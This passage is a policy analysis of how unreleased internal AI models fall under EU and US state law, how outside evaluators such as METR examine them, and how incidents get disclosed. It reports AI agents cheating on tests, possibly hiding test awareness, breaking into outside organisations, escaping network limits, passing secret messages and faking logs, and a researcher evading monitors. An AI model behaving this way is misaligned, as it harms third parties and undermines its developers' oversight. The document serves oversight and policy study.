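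Anthropic already uses Model 2 to generate training data, but whether such work is essential to a product is open to argument.

The teacher's work is arguably essential to the product customers pay for. If the general student learned to program mainly from the teacher's answers, there would be no comparable product without them. The Commission's rule for counting FLOP supports this argument, because it includes the teacher's forward passes on the ground that they contribute to the student's capabilities. It would be odd to count the teacher's work for that reason and then treat it as incidental when deciding whether the Act covers the teacher. The argument is stronger if the developer uses new answers from the teacher to update the student every month.

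The developer can reply that the recital refers to providing a product, which happens after development ends. Once training is complete, the student runs without the teacher, so deleting the teacher would not affect customers. The developer could also have used people or another company's model to write the training data instead. If everything that helps create a product were essential to it, the exception would cover very little of a technology company's work, since failed experiments and internal planning tools also help create products.

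A sensible test would compare the general student with a version trained without the teacher's data. Developers have their own reasons to run such comparisons, at least on a small scale, because generating data is expensive. If the student gets much worse without the teacher's data, the teacher looks essential. If it loses only a point or two on a few benchmarks, the developer has the better argument. The guidelines don't propose this test, but the Commission could ask for the results when it assesses a case.

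The exception may not cover this teacher anyway. Recital 97 also states that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The teacher is presumably such a model, since its compute is fifty times the threshold. The most natural reading is that the exception covers only less capable models.

Even then, the developer could argue that losing an exception doesn't put a model on the market, and that no "relevant" duties exist until something else puts it there. But the guidelines count internal use that is "essential" to a product as placing a model on the market. If making training data counts as essential, the Commission could argue that the Act covers the teacher even without European users, though the same doubt about location would arise as with the coding agent in California.

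The Commission could also argue that teacher and student are legally the same model. The guidelines' rule that one pre-training run makes one model might cover both, since the guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. On a broad reading, the general student is a later stage of the teacher, so selling the student also puts the teacher on the market.

That reading goes too far for students trained from scratch. The annex on compute allows for a parent model different from the model in question, so the Commission must accept that the two can be separate. Under the AI Office's draft, which was more explicit, another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The reading is much stronger for a student made by cutting down the teacher's weights, because that student has no pre-training run of its own.

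### What the training summary reveals

Whether or not the general student poses systemic risk, its developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The teacher's answers are part of that content, so the summary should cover them, but the Act doesn't itself require the developer to name the model that wrote them. Any duty to name an unreleased teacher would have to come from the Commission's July 2025 template for these summaries, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* covers. Naming the teacher would reveal that it exists, but not what it can do.

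Officials can learn more from the student's technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the training process, data and computing resources, and the AI Office can request it. Companies that build on the student also receive information about where its training data came from. An honest account of the data's origin would have to mention an in-house teacher, though perhaps only as "an internal model". If the developer released a general-purpose student under a free and open-source licence, it would not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for those companies, unless the student posed systemic risk. It would still have to publish the training-data summary.

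A developer notifying the AI Office that the student had crossed 10^25 FLOP would have to explain its estimate and account for the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. If it gave both that compute figure and the number of tokens, an engineer at the AI Office could work out roughly how many parameters the teacher uses. The developer could avoid this by describing its method in more general terms.

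If the Act covers the teacher, the developer must publish a separate summary of the teacher's training content, which would reveal that the teacher exists. A company that wants to keep the teacher secret therefore has a strong reason to argue that the Act doesn't apply.

### California's count

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes a model's own training and later fine-tuning, but not the teacher's training when a student is trained from scratch. Even if California counted the 4 × 10^25 FLOP for soft labels, the general student would have less than half the compute needed to be a frontier model. The developer can therefore sell both students without publishing a transparency report on either.

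A state lawyer might argue that distillation modifies the teacher, so the student's compute total should include the teacher's. This argument is weak when the student is a new network with its own parameters. It would be more convincing if the developer had made the student from the teacher's weights, because the further training would then look like fine-tuning.

The teacher was trained with five times the threshold compute, so it is a frontier model from the start. If the developer also meets the revenue test, the duties on internal use apply, including the quarterly summaries. The result in New York and Illinois is probably the same.

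The table assumes that the developer meets California's revenue test and trained both students from scratch.

| | Teacher | General student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Disputed | Yes | Probably not |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Yes, if the Act covers it | Only if the teacher's output adds over 7 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
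| EU public summary of training content | Only if the Act covers it | Yes | Probably not |
| Frontier model under SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| California transparency report | No, because it isn't released | No | No |
| California summaries of internal risk | Yes | No | No |

If the Act doesn't cover the teacher model, the AI Office can ask for documents on the general-purpose student model, while California receives a short confidential summary about the teacher. Neither authority would necessarily learn how much the two models differ.

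### Why tests of a student don't bound its teacher

Anyone, including officials, can buy the students and test them to learn about the teacher. A student's success is some evidence that the teacher has the same ability. If the general student solves difficult chemistry problems that its other training data didn't cover, the teacher can probably solve them too. A student's failure is much weaker evidence that the teacher lacks an ability, because the developer decides what to teach and may have left out chemistry altogether or removed the dangerous parts. The narrow student, for example, can't answer any chemistry questions, even though the same teacher helped to train it.

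A student model's size also limits what it can learn, and the limit varies by task. Erben and colleagues describe results on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. But smaller models still seemed to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects. These models are old and the test is narrow, so the exact numbers matter little now, but the results suggest that a student can come close to a much larger model on one test and remain far behind it elsewhere.

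Even the student's own limits are hard to establish. Erben and colleagues point out that a model with the ability to do a task may still fail it because the tester gave it poor instructions. A developer can also train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. And the teacher may have tools and computing time inside the company that no customer gets with the student, so it could succeed at tasks the student fails for lack of them.

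A student's score isn't a strict minimum for the teacher's score either. If the developer trains the student on only the best of every ten teacher answers, the student may learn to do on the first attempt what the teacher manages one time in ten, and could then beat the teacher's average on that task. The student could also learn from the rest of its training data to do things the teacher does poorly.

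Tests might still give officials reason to suspect that a teacher exists. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, as a check on companies that under-report it. The general student would stand out if it matched rivals trained with ten times as much compute. But better data or a more efficient training method could produce the same result, and the developer could truthfully say it had counted everything the guidelines require.

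## What external evaluators are allowed to see

Tests of a released student model can't establish what its unreleased teacher can do. Outsiders have to examine the teacher itself, which requires its developer's permission. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, seems to have published more about unreleased models than any other outside group. Apollo Research and Redwood Research do similar work, and the British government has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute.

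### From invitation to publication

External evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer invites them. METR's *Featured Research*, a dated list of its work, separates partnerships with a developer from evaluations with no company involvement. The only models listed in the second group came from DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR could test those because they were already public.

For a while, developers rarely invited external evaluators to test their models. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. METR's own list of reports fits this account. Nearly seventeen months passed between its report on GPT-4 and Claude and its next one, on GPT-4o in August 2024.

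A developer that plans to launch a model has reason to invite outside testers, because customers and officials will ask whether the model is safe. If the developer plans no launch, outsiders may not know the model exists. The developer might still want help understanding the model, or somebody credible to confirm its account after an accident.

The developer then chooses which version to hand over. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint (the saved copy of the model at the end of training) and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. Tests with the guardrails show what a customer could get the model to do, while tests without them come closer to showing what it is capable of, which matters more for a model whose users are the developer's own researchers. Internal models lack fixed versions, so an evaluator could spend a month testing one that the staff have already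 replaced.

Access also varies in depth. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can reveal whether the model solved a task or cheated. In addition, OpenAI answered a questionnaire and told METR about internal incidents. For an internal model, this background information may matter more than the API, because the risk depends on what the model can access and who is monitoring it.

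A launch date limits how long evaluators can test a model. When no launch is planned, they can take longer. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 on a study that included unreleased models. But the developer can also postpone the evaluation, because no one outside the company is waiting for the result.

The last step is publication, where the evaluator of an internal model is in a much weaker position. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement but could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. A launch makes a good deal of information public, but if the model never launches, nearly everything the evaluator learned stays confidential, and the developer controls publication of almost the whole report.

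### Tests close to a launch

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when nobody outside Anthropic could use it as a product. Anthropic announced the model's restricted release on 7 April. On 8 May, METR added the result to its public chart, noting that it was at the upper limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. METR and Anthropic therefore had the result about two months before the public did.

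A review may leave out a model that has been tested. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), written the same spring, assesses part of Anthropic's February risk report. A footnote excludes Mythos Preview and limits the review to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because Anthropic's report made claims only about those. A reader in May could therefore not learn from the review what METR thought about the risks of Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model.

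METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, covered a model that was about to launch. METR gave the model software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, the model could handle tasks that take a person either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR considered none of its estimates robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is reasonable, but an evaluation that has to rely on the developer's scores is not fully independent.

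METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, since this meant OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR said it would worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* mentions a less reassuring result from Apollo Research, which also had early access. Apollo found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

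By 8 July OpenAI was running a more capable internal model alongside Sol, and agents based on the two models broke into Hugging Face a few days later. METR's June conclusions didn't cover the more capable model. It is not clear whether OpenAI already had it working during the evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale. By then, OpenAI had disclosed a stronger unreleased model, the one behind its mathematics results, but the institute's published figures are for Astra and Sol.

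METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic's staff were already using the unreleased Model 2 by then. In this case METR knew about the unreleased models, because some of its staff were at Anthropic studying data on them. Launch evaluations and studies of internal models can happen at the same time at the same company, and anyone who reads only the launch evaluation may miss the study of internal models, which is the more important of the two.

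### Reviews that don't wait for a launch

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR had already decided that testing one model at a time was the wrong approach.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI first gave METR access, in February and March 2026, to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how staff used them. METR tested the models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected reports of incidents and information about how the models work and how the companies monitor them.

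METR published the results on 19 May as its Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

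In the same exercise, David Rein attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. He got past some of the monitors with only modest effort, although METR thought current models would find this very hard.

This is the best evidence so far that outsiders can examine internal models at several rival companies without waiting for a launch. It is less useful for learning how far ahead those models are, because METR was studying the risk of losing control of AI systems and stated its main findings for the companies as a group. An official couldn't use those findings to tell which company had the strongest model or by how much. The companies also agreed to let METR in, so the result isn't evidence about a developer that would have refused.

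An accident, the July break-in, led to the closest look at a model that its developer did not intend to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to this model, an internal research prototype. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist to study the agents' behaviour, and they published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

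External researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the work was planned for two days but grew to three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from the incomplete set, possibly without knowing how incomplete it was.

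The agreed scope covered what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to fix the problem. Wijk and colleagues were reconstructing an event, not measuring everything the prototype could do.

METR's longest study took place at Anthropic and ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR mainly concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

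The study also revealed models that outsiders hadn't known about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered Model 2 and two newer models, which METR called Model 3 and Model 4. Model 3 finished training in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report, could be one of these models under another name. Even so, an outside body told the public about unreleased models within weeks of their completion, which none of the American state laws requires.

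For its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It published the review on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after that July date. In August, thezvi had already complained that a one-month lag between events and a risk report, acceptable a year earlier, now seemed like quite a while. By November, Anthropic had trained two more models, so the review's conclusions about July's models were mostly of historical interest.

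Government testers have published less about internal models. Neither the UK institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, seems to have published a review of a model meant only for internal use, though they may have done such work confidentially. The American government's review of new frontier models is voluntary, so a developer that isn't releasing a model can decline to take part.

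### Who controls the text

The terms of publication changed several times in 2026. The table compares METR's main engagements with OpenAI and Anthropic between June and November.

| Work | Models concerned | Developer's control over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | About to launch | OpenAI had to approve the post | Nothing that METR considered a problem |
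| Hugging Face investigation, August | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Nothing important, except where the authors noted it |
| Misalignment review, October | Those in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication | Nothing |
| Study of research speed, November | Released models and Models 2, 3 and 4 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

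The review with the strictest contract terms had the fewest cuts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The November study went much deeper, and much more was cut from it. How much a developer removes seems to depend less on the contract than on how much the evaluators have seen, and they have to see a lot to study an unreleased model well.

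Before the November study, METR secured one protection, the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The terms appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

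METR warned the public not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. OpenAI had said informally that it would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR sometimes studies only public models, which avoids these negotiations. On 20 November, two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence from released models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Outsiders can check this kind of work far more easily, but it leaves out developers' most advanced unreleased models.

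### What embedded evaluators were promised

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer over a long period, somewhat like bank examiners in large banks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in in an essay on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic intended to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and uses its models. Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

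Earlier in the negotiations, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas included having employees watch evaluators while they worked and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

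Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Those staff assessed Model 2, so the METR team should also be able to examine unreleased models.

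Anthropic can't block what METR's team publishes, but it can ask the team to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may publicly explain a removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Only METR has this level of access. Other evaluators may get less information but still publish without approval, while those doing narrow reviews, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

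These terms did not apply to the study that METR published in November, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study's heavy redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic broke its October promise, but they do raise a question about how the promise will work. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Most material of that sort doesn't obviously belong in the categories that Anthropic announced, so either METR's embedded team will be able to publish similar evidence or Anthropic will have to read its categories broadly. Anthropic's October post suggests the second, since it describes information about computing power and training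 as too sensitive to make public.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still completing its contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The four agreements it signed in November let Apollo Research work with some unreleased models, but with less access than employees have.

By December, both companies had some form of embedded evaluation. Anthropic's version is more ambitious, and its first good test will come when METR writes a report that Anthropic would rather not see published.

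### Dependence on the developer

An evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason to please it. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies let it use their models for free. Donors have made it easier for METR to refuse payment. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

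Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test safeguards and judge whether models behave in line with human values, and Anthropic will pay it directly. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, opposes giving the role to firms that do other significant business with the lab. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it could still lose a valuable relationship over an unwelcome report. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

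Evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood stood by their findings from the August investigation, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

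That admission deserves more weight than most of the outside criticism because it comes from the people who did the work. METR will also disagree with a developer that hosts it, as it did with Anthropic in November over the company's warning threshold. Its record suggests that dependence on developers affects the tone and emphasis of its reports more than their conclusions. But this evidence comes from cases where the developer let the evaluator in and allowed a report to be published, and outsiders would not know about an evaluation that a developer quietly declined.

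Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who have followed the story may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

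A government could reduce evaluators' dependence on developers by licensing evaluators and giving them a right of entry. California's governor signed two bills in September that move towards licensing. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on the labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

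### Secrets, staff and security

McCandlish made a fair case for confidentiality but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz particularly regretted that Anthropic had cut the analysis of what might slow progress. Forecasters would have found that analysis especially useful.

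A second evaluator, or a government office with secure facilities, could check unpublished evidence by reading the full version and confirming that it supports the conclusions. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* takes a similar middle position. It accepts that transparency can conflict with security, and asks labs to disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for managing risk, including for models that are not public, without revealing everything about those models.

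External evaluators are a security risk because each one adds laptops, accounts and people that could leak or steal information. An unreleased model without guardrails would be especially valuable to a thief. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed inside the organisation, and limits who knows what. As a result, a METR researcher who knows something important about one lab may not be able to tell the colleague who is assessing another. METR also sets these rules itself, and outsiders can't easily confirm how well they work.

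Staffing is a harder problem, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees and the labs have thousands. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does, and that large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

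Krell is right that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic, since they can't check every training run and every change of permissions. But they can find out what the strongest internal model is, look at its test results and ask what it has access to. Two and a half people learned a great deal about Models 2, 3 and 4 in eleven weeks. The shortage of evaluators would be more serious if every large developer wanted embedded teams at once, especially if labs barred evaluators from working for a rival at the same time.

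More staff wouldn't fix the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that assessments become less accurate as systems get more complex, and called the evaluation of several agents working together "a mess". Internal models often run as many agents working together with wide permissions. An evaluator inside the company can at least watch them do their real jobs, which no test through an API allows.

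## What incident reports and insiders reveal, and how late

External evaluators need the developer's invitation to examine an unreleased model, but outsiders can also learn about one when it causes an accident or an employee talks. They learned in both ways several times in 2026, often months after the event. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to report some incidents to officials. Only the Californian and European rules were in force that year, and California's officials decided that the state's rules did not cover the best-known accident.

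### What developers have to report

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
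- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York copied California's definition of an incident and shortened the deadline. The amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it concludes that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours.

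The laws share a definition of a reportable incident that very few events meet. This matters more than the difference between the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines, which legal summaries such as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* stress. All the deadlines run from the developer's discovery of an incident, so a company that notices one three months late can still report it on time.

In all three states, the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But this rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model broke into a hospital's network but had not yet hurt anyone, the break-in might not qualify, even if the danger were urgent.

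California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer does not have to name the model. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have reported its own break-in. However, the office is required to review only those from developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

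The EU's definition is wider, with no minimum of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice gives its signatories between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, the deadline is five days after the company learns of the model's part in it. An incident during testing can count, but a developer that thinks the Act doesn't cover an internal model may conclude that it has nothing to report.

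### How long the disclosures took

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, despite instructions to keep them private. According to Transformer, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. Two months before the disclosure, OpenAI had celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour.

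The Hugging Face breach became public much faster because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

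On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic and OpenAI had both told the European Commission first.

Two other cases took longer to come out. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. The Australian government learned on 10 September of an incident on 18 June at the online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

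OpenAI was quicker after an internal research model got past the limits on its network access on 20 September. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and had disclosed this by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). unwire.hk, a Hong Kong technology site, reports that OpenAI gave the full dates of the pause, 20 September to 1 October, in a post on 18 November.

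Dashes in the table mark missing dates.

| Event in 2026 | Unreleased model involved? | Developer discovered it | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | Yes, alongside Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | – | European Commission, before 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI model posts results to GitHub, by 11 May | Yes | – | – | 20 July, from OpenAI |
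| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Unclear | – | – | September, from Reuters |
| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | Unclear | – | 10 September, 84 days later | – |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Yes, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 July | European Commission, before 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI model gets past network limits, 20 September | Yes | 20 September | – | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

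The GitHub posting, the German hijacking and the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins all took ten weeks or more to become public. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach within a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack. OpenAI's quick disclosure in September followed two months of investigations and press attention. Six cases are too few to prove that outside pressure shortens the delay, and the companies may have needed some of the time to find out what had happened.

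A company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not revealed any containment failures. By September, Meta had disclosed incidents, according to Mission Local.

None of the three state laws requires a developer whose model breaks into a company's systems to tell that company. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, so the hacked company can have a stronger duty to disclose than the developer.

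### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on social media in July that the breach "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws. A longer article he wrote with a colleague, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), is more cautious. It goes through the definition clause by clause and calls the answer "far from clear".

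Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, which excludes the categories for access to weights and loss of control. It also caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. A fall in a company's share price would not count towards that figure, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value.

That leaves the category for deception. One of its conditions is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public reports didn't say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the agents might just have used every available means to finish the task. Evidence published in August makes deception much easier to show. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity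 logs. Faked logs mislead anyone who relies on them to monitor the agents, so they also help to meet another condition, that the deception subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better. The exclusion is a much better match for a case from April, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and it did.

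The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that a breach with no injuries and little financial damage is far from a mass-casualty event. One could answer that the clause requires only increased risk, and that the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did both at once. But the increase must be in the risk of harm above the law's high thresholds, and the law doesn't explain how large an increase is "material".

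California officials decided the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", sixteen days before the investigators published their findings about the logs. The office seems to have kept that position, since a spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

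Arnold was right about how the law would work in practice. His original claim about the text now looks a little too confident, since most of the conditions are probably met and the outcome depends on the vaguest one. The GitHub posting is a much weaker candidate, because a model that publishes its results openly is disobeying its developer but hardly deceiving it.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition gets the order of events wrong. The law requires a report only after a company has privately determined whether its agents were deceptive and how much risk they showed, but officials need reports to find out those things. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

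### Attempts to change the definition

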